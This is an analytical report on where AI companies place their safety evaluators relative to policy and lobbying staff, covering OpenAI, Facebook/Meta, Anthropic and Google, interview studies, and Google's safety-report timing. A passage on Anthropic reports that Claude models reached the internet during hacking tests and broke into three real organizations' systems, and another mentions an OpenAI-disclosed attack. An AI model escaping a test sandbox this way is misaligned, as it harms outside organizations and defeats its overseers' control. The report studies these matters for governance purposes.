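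However, a successful paper can't show what OpenAI chose not to study or publish. Monitoring is valuable to a company that wants to sell AI agents, so research on it would probably have found support under almost any team structure. Research on whether OpenAI should slow down has less commercial appeal. Even the monitoring work has become contentious, since Balesni's job before his dismissal included OpenAI's commitments to keep AI monitorable.

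### The five tests

OpenAI's safety staff probably do best on access to models and the people who build them. They now work under the same vice president as many of the researchers, and no one who left in 2026 is reported to have complained of being kept away from new models. But OpenAI has published no figure for its safety teams' computing power since its promise in 2023.

The safety leaders' independence looks weak because they report to Glaese, a research executive. An objection to a launch therefore goes first to someone whose colleagues want the model released. This arrangement could help if she takes the objection seriously, because she has more influence over the model's development than a separate safety chief would.

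The power of OpenAI's safety staff over releases is uncertain. After it dissolved the Superalignment team, OpenAI created a safety and security committee, but only to make recommendations, according to Goldman. The company paused internal access to its model for long tasks, and The News International reported that it was pausing training when Robinson left. Both pauses are evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept a delay. In the published accounts, though, executives decide whether to delay, and there is no clear case of safety staff stopping a launch that executives wanted.

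Freedom to publish may be the most important test here, because OpenAI's critics describe the same kind of pressure that Google's staff feared from global affairs. Kokotajlo said in 2024 that OpenAI's communications and lobbying arms had gained influence over which research on AGI risks was fit to publish, and described a "chilling effect". OpenAI's safety researchers did not work in a policy division at the time, so if his account is accurate, moving evaluators away from lobbyists does little to protect them unless the company also limits what the lobbyists may review.

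Kahn reported that until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements not to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that he was embarrassed by it and would have it changed, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Because of the threat of losing shares, public complaints from before May 2024 probably understate how many people were unhappy.

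### The board crisis and commercial pressure

Some of the harm that critics attribute to the dissolution came before it, so the dissolution can't have been the cause. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, before it told the Superalignment team's remaining members that the team was ending. The hurried testing was already over by then, and this team didn't test products. The shortage of computing power and Kokotajlo's resignation also came before the dissolution.

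In November 2023, OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to fire Altman. Employees rebelled, Altman returned within days, and several directors who had focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting computing power afterward, as might be expected after Sutskever, its most influential leader, had sided against the chief executive and stopped coming to work. A sixth source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start. An existing shortage could easily have worsened, so the two accounts conflict mainly over how much the board crisis added to it.

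Commercial pressure would probably have hurt the team even without the crisis. ChatGPT had made OpenAI a consumer business that constantly needed chips, and a project that might produce results in four years was competing for them with products that customers wanted immediately. Microsoft broke up its ethics team under similar pressure, without a board revolt. The pressure at OpenAI continued long after the crisis, and by 2026 Altman was telling employees to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, according to Engadget.

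Altman's views are another likely cause. In the New Yorker's investigation, which Tech Brew summarized, he said his outlook doesn't match much of traditional AI safety. A chief executive with that outlook could have reduced the team's resources in any year, even if Sutskever had stayed.

The dissolution itself probably did damage in two ways. It removed the group with the clearest claim to the promised computing power, so nobody was left whose job was to keep asking for it. It also ended the shared program that junior researchers had joined, which may have persuaded a few more of them to leave. If OpenAI had appointed a new leader and kept the team together, some of them might have stayed, though they would still have had to ask the same executives for computing power every quarter.

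## Risk staff beside the policy arm at Meta and elsewhere

At Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, the same chain of executives managed the staff who dealt with governments and the staff who wrote the rules for users' posts. Employees argued about this arrangement in writing, and many of the documents later became public. Google's evaluators are moving into a similar position, under managers who also oversee lobbyists. At OpenAI, the lobbyists who reportedly influenced what researchers could publish worked in a different part of the company from the researchers.

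### The dispute over Facebook's content rules

Joel Kaplan, a former official in George W. Bush's administration, ran Facebook's lobbying and government relations. People who knew of the company's internal debates said that fear of alienating conservatives had affected how Facebook handled fake news, Russian manipulation and political advertising, according to *How conservatives learned to wield power inside Facebook* (Anchorage Daily News, February 2020).

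In 2021, lawyers for Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave Congress a large set of internal papers. The most detailed one on this subject is *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a note that a departing employee posted for colleagues in December 2020. Business Insider, summarizing a Politico report, described the author as a data scientist. According to the note, the public policy and communications teams routinely gave input on enforcing rules, drafting new ones and designing the algorithms that rank posts. The note says these teams "often block changes when they see that they could harm powerful political actors".

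Several of the note's examples concern misinformation. In early 2020, public policy staff challenged several decisions to label publishers as repeat offenders. Most of the publishers were large conservative ones, such as Breitbart and PragerU, and Facebook overturned many of the labels. In one challenge, staff warned that the publisher was "extremely sensitive" and had already publicly complained about bias.

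In another example, Facebook made up a rule to exempt a single video. In 2019 an anti-abortion page posted a video claiming that abortion is never medically necessary. An outside fact-checker rated the claim false, and Facebook labeled the video accordingly. After Republican senators complained, Facebook lodged its own complaint against the fact-checkers, arguing that they had ties to advocacy groups. It then declared the video ineligible for fact-checking under a draft policy that, as far as the author knew, it never formally released. The fact-checkers' professional network later upheld the rating but found that they should have disclosed those ties, so Facebook had a fair point about disclosure.

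The most serious example comes from India, where Facebook's head of public policy opposed labeling a politician a "dangerous individual" over hate speech. A company spokesman acknowledged that she had raised the political fallout, but said her opposition wasn't the only factor in letting him stay on the platform. A mistake there could have done serious harm. According to Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which helped create a public archive of the Facebook papers, internal documents listed India as one of five countries where the risk of societal violence was severe or worse.

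Facebook said that policy staff contributed translation, knowledge of local politics and advice on regulatory risk to these decisions. In *Employees pleaded with Facebook to stop letting politicians bend rules*, The Irish Times printed a broader reply from a spokesman, who denied that the company profited at the expense of people's safety and said it had more than 40,000 people working to protect them. Kaplan had said that he "consistently pushed for fair treatment of all publishers" whatever their views. The company declined to say what had come of internal discussions about separating the teams.

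One employee selected the cases in the note, some of them from press reports. A colleague who agreed that Facebook should write and enforce its rules fairly still disputed some of the examples. But the note quotes requests that policy staff had filed, and other employees independently made the same complaint. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most of the disputes at Google or OpenAI.

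### Proposals for a firewall

Many employees blamed the reporting line rather than bad faith among their colleagues. In June 2020 the engineering lead for Civic Integrity, which worked on elections and political harm, asked Facebook to separate content policy from public policy. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer, had made a similar argument a month earlier, writing that it is hard to make decisions on principle "when you are also measured on your ability" to keep politicians from regulating the company.

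The December note proposed that public policy staff maintain relationships with governments and explain decisions to them, but not make the decisions. Its author pointed out that Facebook already separated these roles for advertising rules. Another employee noted that Twitter kept them in separate reporting chains. A September 2020 memo, which The Irish Times also described, cited Twitter and Google as rivals with more distinct safety teams. By January 2024, Google's trust and safety staff were in global affairs.

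Colleagues raised two objections to the proposal. One employee feared that enforcing rules without regard to politics might provoke governments into banning, taxing or breaking up the company, which would end whatever good it did. Another thought that Facebook was already removing too much speech and that an independent team would remove more. The author admitted that the trade-off was hard. The second objection is reasonable for content rules, because a firewalled team of employees, unlike politicians, does not answer to voters. It is much weaker for tests of whether a model helps someone build a weapon.

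The note also describes senior Facebook executives, sometimes including chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, making the final call on whether prominent posts broke a rule. In Tech Policy Press' *One Man's Outsized Influence on Facebook*, the journalist Benjamin Wofford discussed Kaplan's part in the response to Donald Trump's May 2020 post threatening protesters with military force. When a case reaches the chief executive, a firewall lower down can only ensure that he hears an opinion lobbyists haven't edited.

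### The Oversight Board's request

In 2022, the Oversight Board, a body that Facebook created to review its decisions on posts, examined cross-check, a system that gave selected users' posts extra review before Meta removed them. The board found that cross-check was built more directly around business concerns than around the vulnerable and important voices Meta said it protected. At one point, 42% of the posts in the most protected category came from the United States and Canada, which had 9% of Facebook's monthly users and brought in the most revenue per person. Meta gave the board no sign that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Without such tracking, Meta couldn't easily have noticed if political or commercial pressure was distorting those decisions.

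The board asked Meta to ensure that the team in charge of posts of human-rights or public-interest importance did not report to public policy or government relations. Meta agreed in part. It replied that Global Operations, which reports separately from public policy, managed the list of protected users, and that this separation helped keep reviews independent of political influence. But Meta said it would keep consulting public policy staff, and added that all teams "ultimately ladder up to the same leadership".

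Meta thus accepted, at least for this team, that reporting lines affect independence. Its answer also shows that a separate reporting line guarantees little, because lobbyists can still influence a decision if someone has to consult them. For Google's evaluators, sharing a division with lobbyists may matter less than whether those lobbyists review a finding before the people deciding on a release see it.

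The Facebook cases are an imperfect guide to that. Facebook's enforcement decisions directly affected politicians, who complained, and its lobbyists regularly dealt with those same politicians. A CBRN result doesn't directly affect any politician. A study of emotional dependence on chatbots is closer to the Facebook cases, since it could support a law that Google's lobbyists are trying to weaken.

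### What became of Meta's risk teams

Separating Facebook's integrity staff from its lobbyists would not have solved all of the staff's problems. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Facebook hobbled team tasked with stemming harmful content*, Zuckerberg agreed to create an Integrity team but at first gave it no extra staff, so a small group had to divide its time between election tools and harmful political content. As the team grew, it had to explain how each new measure might affect growth and engagement.

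Facebook broke up Civic Integrity in December 2020, about a month after the US presidential election, and spread its members across other integrity teams. Haugen, who had worked there, told *60 Minutes* that this was when she stopped trusting the company to invest enough in safety. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, said Facebook had merged the team into a larger group to apply the team's methods beyond elections. The team's engineering lead had asked for the firewall six months before the breakup, though the two may be unrelated.

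Critics connected the breakup with the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, which some participants had organized partly on Facebook. The connection is hard to test because Facebook, according to Haugen, had also relaxed temporary election safeguards after the vote, which could have had the same effect even if the team had stayed together. The breakup more clearly contributed to Haugen's decision to become a whistleblower.

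Meta's Responsible Innovation team had about two dozen people, including engineers and ethicists, who looked for possible harms in products still in development. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that Meta had disbanded the team. Meta said most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company, but it didn't guarantee them jobs. A month later, Microsoft began to disperse its Ethics and Society team, which did very similar work.

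In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had split up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in responsible AI and that the change would help that work grow. This is a common argument for putting safety staff beside product developers, and Sundar Pichai used it at Google five months later. The staff probably saw new models earlier after the move, but they now worked for managers with products to release.

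NPR reported in May 2025, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones. In October it cut jobs in its risk organization and told staff that automated reviews had reduced the need for those jobs.

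Like Microsoft's questionnaire, Meta's can miss a risk that the product team hasn't recognized. Most changes to an app are trivial, so the 90% figure isn't alarming in itself. Who decides which changes count as low-risk matters more, as does how often Meta checks those decisions against a human review.

Meta does not appear to have published figures on how many launches any of these teams altered, so outsiders can't measure what it lost by breaking them up. In 2026 it joined the companies that promised the White House they would have internal safety teams by December 31, though it had already disbanded two teams that might have qualified.

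### Anthropic's evaluators leave the policy division

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put evaluators and policy staff together well before Google moved King's team. Goldman (2025), in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, described the Frontier Red Team, about 15 researchers who tested whether models could be used for hacking, biological research or autonomous action. The team worked in the policy division under co-founder Jack Clark, who called the placement "a very intentional decision". Most of Anthropic's other safety staff, including those working on users' mental health, worked under its technical leaders.

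Under this arrangement, the team ran thousands of tests, and its results led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any earlier model. These included tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and filters against questions about chemical and nuclear weapons. Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional. The team's work is probably the best evidence for Google's view that evaluators can work well from a policy division. But Clark had helped to found the company, which gave him a standing with the model builders that few policy heads have.

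On March 11, 2026, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, led by Clark, who became head of public benefit. The institute combines the Frontier Red Team with two groups that study how people use AI and how it affects jobs. It began with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Sarah Heck took over public policy as a separate team and reports to company president Daniela Amodei, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026).

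The evaluators therefore kept their manager, but he no longer manages the company's lobbying. Five months later, Google made the opposite change for its own evaluators.

| | Anthropic Institute | Google's AI responsibility team after the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 30 people at launch, in three groups | About 90 people |
| Remit | Limits of models' abilities, effects on society and the economy, work on AI and the law | CBRN risk, effects of chatbots on users |
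| Place in the company | Under a co-founder, apart from public policy | In the division that handles public policy |
| Access | Anthropic says it has information that only model builders possess | Assurances from Helen King, reported by the press |
| Publication | Public promise to report candidly | Assurances from King, reported by the press |

Anthropic's promises are public, so outsiders can hold the company to them more easily than they can hold Google to King's assurances. But the promises are still loose, because the announcement doesn't set a deadline for releasing findings, name anyone who can veto a paper, or specify who Clark reports to. It also doesn't mention computing power.

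The separation from advocacy is incomplete as well. According to Anthropic, Heck's team works on subjects where the company already has positions, such as export controls and model transparency, while the institute is supposed to tell the public what the company is learning. But in July 2026 Logan Graham, who leads the Frontier Red Team, called for industry-wide safety standards (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*). A skeptical legislator now gets the test results and the request for rules from the same person. Graham may well be right, though, and it would be odd to forbid people who find dangers to propose remedies.

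### Faster warnings and slanted ones

Evaluators who work near policy staff can get their findings to governments sooner and get help in return. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test whether its models gave away sensitive nuclear information, and Goldman reported that they did not. Anthropic and the agency then built a tool that flags worrying conversations about nuclear subjects. A company needs trusted contacts in government for such work, since most of the relevant knowledge is secret. Anthropic says on its *Frontier Red Team* page that the team's researchers turn technical findings into evidence for national security and policy decision-makers.

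That may not require a shared manager. Anthropic has advertised a job connecting its policy, red-team, alignment, safeguards and legal staff with government safety institutes and outside evaluators. Google could have hired a few people for a role like this and left King's team in DeepMind.

People usually worry that policy staff will soften or delay bad news, as Facebook's reportedly did when a decision might anger politicians. At Anthropic there could also be pressure to play up bad news, because the company argues that powerful AI is coming soon and needs rules, and a frightening test result supports that argument. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using safety fears to get rules that hurt rivals. Amodei called the accusation "an outrageous lie". Wendy Anderson, a former Pentagon official, told Goldman that companies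 known for safety help to shape the rules and win access to the most valuable government work.

In *Anthropic Against Itself*, Leicht argues that Anthropic can't remain a leading developer, a main source of information about AI and a strong voice in policy debates all at once. He was writing soon after the company supported California's SB 53, when critics were accusing it of pursuing an agenda. On his view, even accurate findings lose some of their value because people who dislike the company's politics can dismiss them. Moving the evaluators out of the policy division may have been partly a response to that problem, though Anthropic didn't give it as a reason.

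A policy division's effect on evaluators probably depends on what the company wants from governments. Facebook wanted politicians to leave it alone, and its policy staff resisted decisions that would provoke them. Google has to reassure regulators in many countries about products that billions of people use, so the more likely danger for King's team is that its findings will be softened.

### The five tests

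Working beside policy staff doesn't seem to automatically reduce evaluators' access to models and the people who build them. Anthropic's team could test the newest models in 2025, and Facebook's integrity staff worked directly on the company's ranking systems. Distance from DeepMind could still hurt King's team, but the harm would come more from leaving the laboratory than from joining the lobbyists.

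Independence was the weak point at Facebook. The December note quotes an employee who had heard from many colleagues on the content policy team that they felt pressured to make recommendations that suited policymakers. Such pressure leaves little evidence, because people who know what their managers want may never write a recommendation that someone would have to overrule.

Neither Facebook's risk staff nor Anthropic's evaluators are known to have had the power to block a release. At Facebook, executives vetoed the safety staff's proposals. In July 2020 the company dropped a set of changes to group recommendations, partly because it feared being accused of political bias before the election. Anthropic's evaluators have influence because test results can trigger stricter safeguards under a published policy, but the company still released Opus 4. Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told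 Goldman that the true test would come when a danger raised by the policy team conflicted with Anthropic's business interests.

Staffing varied more with the company's priorities than with the reporting line. Meta cut or dispersed risk teams in engineering and product organizations, while Anthropic expanded the groups it put under Clark. Anthropic was growing very fast, so Clark's management may have had little to do with the expansion.

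Anthropic has the best record on freedom to publish among the companies that placed evaluators near policy staff. Its Frontier Red Team had explicit instructions to publicize its findings. The hardest case so far came on July 30, 2026, when a post under the team's name, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and broken into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had looked for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and it might have had trouble keeping them quiet once it found them, but it published an account of its own failure within ten days of OpenAI's disclosure. Facebook's employees had also documented their company's problems, but the public read those documents only after one employee took them out of the company.

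## Interviews with people who do this work inside companies

The complaints in Facebook's internal papers came from employees writing to one another. Researchers have gathered similar accounts more systematically by interviewing ethics and safety staff at many companies and promising not to name them. These studies describe how staff with little formal power get colleagues to help them, which organization charts and published rules don't show. They can't settle whether Google was right to move Helen King's team.

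### Influence without authority

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff at technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 employees or more. One of the researchers worked at Google. They changed the names of people and companies.

Most interviewees could recommend changes to a product but couldn't insist on them. Engineers and product managers were generally friendly, but launch dates and revenue targets came first, so the ethics staff relied on persuasion. Dave, an interviewee who worked in trust and safety, asked around about who had the most influence on a product team, so that those people would be in the room when he presented his results. Kate rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. Ayesha needed engineers' time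 but had to limit her requests. "You're supposed to ping them, but you can't ping them too much," she said.

Persuasion matters most when results are hard to measure. James, a doctoral student interning at a company that depended on user engagement, had to look for proof that restricting a harmful feature would cost the company less than leaving it alone, and he saw none while he was there. A test for a dangerous ability can give managers a score to compare with a threshold, so King's weapons testers may depend less on goodwill than these ethics staff did. Her colleagues who study emotional dependence on chatbots are in a position more like James's.

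An earlier study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), found much the same. In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organizations, mostly in the United States. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author, later directed Twitter's ethics team. Fourteen interviewees did this work alone, and 11 did it as volunteers outside their official jobs. Whether they could resolve an ethical dispute often depended on their network of trusted colleagues. They had been with their employers for more than five years on average, which had given many of them time to build one.

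### What a reorganization breaks

This kind of influence builds up slowly. An engineer helps a tester once, finds that the tester's warning was accurate, and answers the next message sooner. The tester learns which managers will listen and when to approach them. A successor doesn't inherit this trust and knowledge, and they are much less useful once the tester works with different people.

Several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned frequent "reorgs". James had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what his team had already tried. Knowing that might have saved him from repeating old projects. He thought managers were experimenting with the company's structure much as they tested changes to its website.

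James was missing his team's institutional memory, meaning what a group has learned from past work and hasn't fully written down. For a safety team, this might include why testers abandoned a method or which engineer understands an old safeguard. Better records can preserve some of this knowledge, but they can't do much to replace an engineer's trust. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The earlier studies often found that teams kept few records of their responsible-AI work, which made it hard to pass knowledge on. Record-keeping has since become more routine, and some employees' performance targets now include it.

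*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* has less evidence about reorganizations than its abstract suggests. That evidence comes largely from James, an intern, who would have had few contacts to lose. The point about broken relationships is the researchers' own inference. It fits what the other interviewees said about relying on personal ties, but the paper gives no case in which a reorganization broke such a tie and a harmful product got through as a result.

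If the inference is right, a transfer damages a team differently than a dispersal does. Dispersing a team separates the people who know what it has tried and why. King's team moved together with its leader, so it should still have that knowledge. It is more likely to lose its ties to the engineers who build Gemini, though the summer's turnover at Google had already put some of those ties at risk.

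### One request for an early model

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an unfinished model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. She has no authority over the developers, but she works in their laboratory. On Monday an engineer mentions that a promising new version is ready, and she asks him for a copy without the safeguards. Setting it up will take an afternoon and won't help him meet his own targets. But last spring she found a serious bug in his work and told him before she told his manager, so he agrees. By Friday she has a worrying result, and the developers have six weeks to deal with it before the launch.

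The company then moves her to another division and promises in writing that her access will stay the same. She is no longer in the meetings where engineers discuss unfinished versions, so she doesn't hear about the next one until a manager circulates the launch schedule. She files a request. The engineer still likes her, but his manager has told him to queue requests from other divisions, and he would have to justify helping her first. Two weeks later she receives a copy with the safeguards on, because the promise covered "access to models" and didn't specify which version. She asks again, and the right copy arrives eight days before the launch. She finds the same problem as before, but fixing it now would mean delaying the launch, and the product manager who would have to agree has never met her.

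Nobody in this story broke the promise. The tester could complain to the head of her new division, who might get her a copy within a day, but she can't do that every week. A promise that set a deadline and covered versions without safeguards would have helped her more. The example is invented, and most of it doesn't apply to Google's testers if they automatically receive every new version of Gemini.

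Outside evaluators know this problem well. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a system of outside evaluation that depends on the goodwill of a few companies, which invite or pay the evaluators and control the terms. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access like an employee's. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), evaluators without such access may lack the context to judge the risks of a company's internal use of AI. But the tester in the example was an employee all along, so the promised access may not be enough unless the company also specifies which employee's access the evaluators will get.

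### Where ethics staff thought they belonged

People who do this work have long been unsure where it belongs in a company. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people from companies with more than 1,000 employees and a base or sizeable office in California. The interviewees' work overlapped with legal review, policy, research and product design, and they often didn't know whether to report to an inward-facing executive, such as the chief technology officer, or an outward-facing one, such as the chief lawyer.

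One interviewee said that as a company matures, responsibility for ethics moves up from engineering managers, who do the work for ethical reasons, to boards, senior executives and lawyers, whose motive he described as "a care for the company". His account gives some support to both sides of the argument about global affairs, because the work gets the attention of more powerful people, but they worry mainly about the company's exposure.

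Moss and Metcalf returned to the subject in *Ethics Owners* (2020), using interviews and direct observation in Silicon Valley. They argued that technology companies are good at solutions that work at scale, while ethical harms depend on particular settings. If so, a central office that puts every product through the same procedure will miss things that someone close to the product would notice. The two works share authors, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

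### Who agreed to talk

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many declined, citing non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. This could bias the results in either direction, because unhappy employees have more reason to volunteer but those under the most pressure may be too afraid to take part. Rakova and colleagues found many of their interviewees through earlier interviewees, which tends to bring in people who think alike. Readers can't tell how many of the interviewees worked at Google, because the researchers kept the companies anonymous.

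Most of the people interviewed worked on ethics and fairness before 2024, and few if any were testing models for CBRN risk. None of the studies compared a team that a company had moved with a similar team that stayed where it was. The whole field has this weakness. Of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two reported controlled experiments.

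More than 120 of the papers in the review mention that companies give responsible-AI work low priority. With so many researchers reporting it, the problem is probably real, but their agreement doesn't show that moving a team makes it worse. In one of the more useful studies, Vaast returned in 2023 to the same 26 people covered in 2020. They thought AI ethics was now getting more attention, but new laws or the arrival of ChatGPT could explain that change as well as anything their employers did.

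### Newer interviews with testers and developers

Two recent studies cover work closer to that of King's team. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, including company staff, contractors and university researchers.

One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the attackers should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another said that his team had paused the sensors behind a weather-prediction system, and that furious leaders eventually ordered the attacks to stop. Companies usually brought in testers after finishing the software, when a serious flaw would be expensive to fix. Both contractors worked for outside testing firms, but this separation from the developers did not protect them from pressure to go easy.

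A university researcher in the same study gave a reason for keeping some distance, saying that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for flaws along the same lines and become less creative. This is one person's opinion from outside industry, but it makes sense. Google's testers might attack Gemini in more varied ways if they spent less time with the people defending it, though they would still need those people to tell them what had changed in the model.

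For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 10 representatives of for-profit and nonprofit organizations that, like Google, develop AI models. The interviews, held in September 2025, covered tests for social effects such as bias and loss of privacy. One interviewee, from a for-profit developer, said that such tests often ran only if they would "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said they downplayed bias, given the political climate.

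There were only ten interviews, and they didn't cover weapons tests. Still, they strengthen the case for worrying more about King's studies of users than about her team's CBRN work. A division that deals with politicians every day is presumably at least as sensitive to the political climate as that developer was.

Some of the difficulty may have little to do with how a company is organized. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) examined how people evaluated products built on language models in early 2025. Staff at a five-person startup and at a large enterprise described similar trouble turning test results into improvements. The study didn't systematically compare types of organization. But if the researchers are right that the trouble comes from the current state of the technology, King's team would have it in any division.

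### What a central office or a required review can add

A small minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described companies with compulsory reviews, which interviewees usually viewed favorably. Product teams had to complete an impact assessment at the start of development. If it identified a "sensitive use", a committee had to approve the project. (Microsoft uses the same term in its reviews, though the study doesn't name the company.) One interviewee said the process caught problems that could otherwise have been missed while many colleagues were still untrained. Reviewers depend much less on engineers' goodwill under such a rule, because the engineers need the reviewers' approval.

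Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed also hoped that companies would one day require reviews before releasing new features. At a workshop the researchers held afterwards, several groups asked for a veto that nobody could overrule. Interviewees also said that working closely with legal or policy teams helped them.

Deng and colleagues found a likely reason. Staff often win support by pointing to the risk of breaking a law, and this works especially well in companies with established legal and compliance departments, where such risks already get attention and money. This is probably the best support for Google's decision in any of the interviews, because a product manager who would ignore an appeal to ethics may listen to a colleague from compliance.

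Working near the people who build products doesn't guarantee influence. A director at one large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

But reviews designed around compliance can become narrow. A tester at a Chinese social media company told Ren and colleagues that each member of his team monitored an assigned set of keywords and had no broader goal to discuss. An engineer at an e-commerce firm said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, since regulators would target the worst. Staff in several studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed feared that their work was becoming box-ticking.

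The interviewees who gained standing from a central process mostly did so because product teams had to follow a rule, or because a law backed that rule. Moving a team to a central office doesn't create such a rule or law. Google has not publicly said that it gave King's team a new right to review models when it moved them.

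## What the public record shows: safety reports, test results and outside ratings

Readers have to trust the accounts in those interview studies because the researchers withheld participants' names and employers. The public record is easier to check. It includes dated safety reports, some test results that Google publishes, and outside groups' grades of its practices and tests of its models, which provide a fair amount of data to count before and after the August transfer.

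Google doesn't publish how often evaluators' findings delayed or changed a launch, which would be the most useful measure. The available measures reflect safety work only indirectly. A report may be late because the evaluators ran out of time, or only because a lawyer was slow to approve the text. A long report may be thorough or padded, and a good test score depends much more on the model than on where its testers work.

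### When Google published its safety reports

| Model | First use outside Google | Safety documents | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025, free to anyone as an "experimental" release | Model card in mid-April; fuller technical report later in 2025 | About three weeks for the card |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | Model card dated the same day; report on dangerous abilities that month | None for the card |
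| Gemini 4 Argon | About September 30, 2026, for selected cyber defenders; October 13 for everyone | Model card and safety post dated October 13; safety report that month | None for the public, about two weeks for the first users |

The dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, and from Fortune, which reported when the model card appeared. Google DeepMind's own list, *Model cards*, gives only the date of each card's latest update. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that date is June 27, 2025, more than two months after the first version, so a count based on the list alone would be wrong.

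Google became much more punctual with its safety reports between the spring and autumn of 2025. Helen King's evaluators were in DeepMind throughout, so a change of reporting line can't explain the improvement. Public criticism probably helped, as did the EU code of practice, which Google agreed to sign that summer. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also required large developers to publish a safety report when they release a new frontier model. Google therefore had good reasons to publish Argon's report on time, regardless of who managed the evaluators.

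Whether Google published Argon's safety report on time depends on what counts as a release. Kavukcuoglu announced the model on September 30, but Google was withholding it from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Selected defenders got it first, without the usual guardrails, Kovacs reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026). They had the model for about two weeks before the public could read a safety report. Google's framework treats restricted releases as low-risk, which is reasonable if the company vets the users well.

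The restriction also counts in Google's favor. The company held back its strongest model on safety grounds about a month after the transfer was due to start, while under pressure to catch up with its rivals. It isn't public who asked for the restriction. The concern seems to have been hacking, the area where the role of King's team is least clear.

### The missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

On April 2, 2025, a week after the release, the DeepMind spokesperson who vouched for the model's pre-release tests also told Fortune that a safety report was on its way. The next day, though, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company hadn't published a model card because it considered the release experimental.

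A week later there was still no card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared the omission with Google's earlier promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google had pledged to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Each report was supposed to cover tests for dangerous abilities, as far as Google could responsibly disclose them. The company joined a G7 code with a similar commitment that October. In Seoul in May 2024, it promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, took part in assessing its models. Google didn't tell Fortune whether the British or American government institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

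In Google's defense, the promises that Nolan and Kahn quoted set no deadline, and a company may sensibly want to try out a model before writing about it at length. But Google was promoting this model as its most capable yet and letting anybody use it for free, so calling it experimental did not reduce the risk to users.

When the card finally appeared, one AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome", according to Fortune. A later version, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), says the company publishes one detailed technical report per model family, after general release. On that schedule, the public can use a preview for months before Google publishes the details.

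In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the outside bodies that test each model. Google told Time magazine that it was keeping its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks, some by outside testers. That may well have been true, but Google's reply didn't address the main complaint, which was about when it published its safety reports.

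If the spokesperson was right, the evaluators worked in the same laboratory as the developers and finished before the launch, yet the public still had to wait for the card. Working close to the developers therefore didn't ensure timely disclosure, and access to the model was evidently not the obstacle. Somebody decided to launch before the card was ready, and the evaluators either didn't object or were overruled.

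It is hard to say whether global affairs would have done better. Its staff deal with angry legislators, so they might have pressed for the card to be released at the same time as the model, but they might equally have advised saying less.

### Weapons tests before the transfer

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes CBRN testing done while King's team was still in DeepMind. Evaluators gave the model multiple-choice questions, which can show whether it has the knowledge an attacker would need but not whether it could help an attacker carry out the work. They then asked open-ended questions about different kinds of attackers and equipment. In a third kind of test, experts tried to get more help from the model with each stage of an attack than a person could find on the web.

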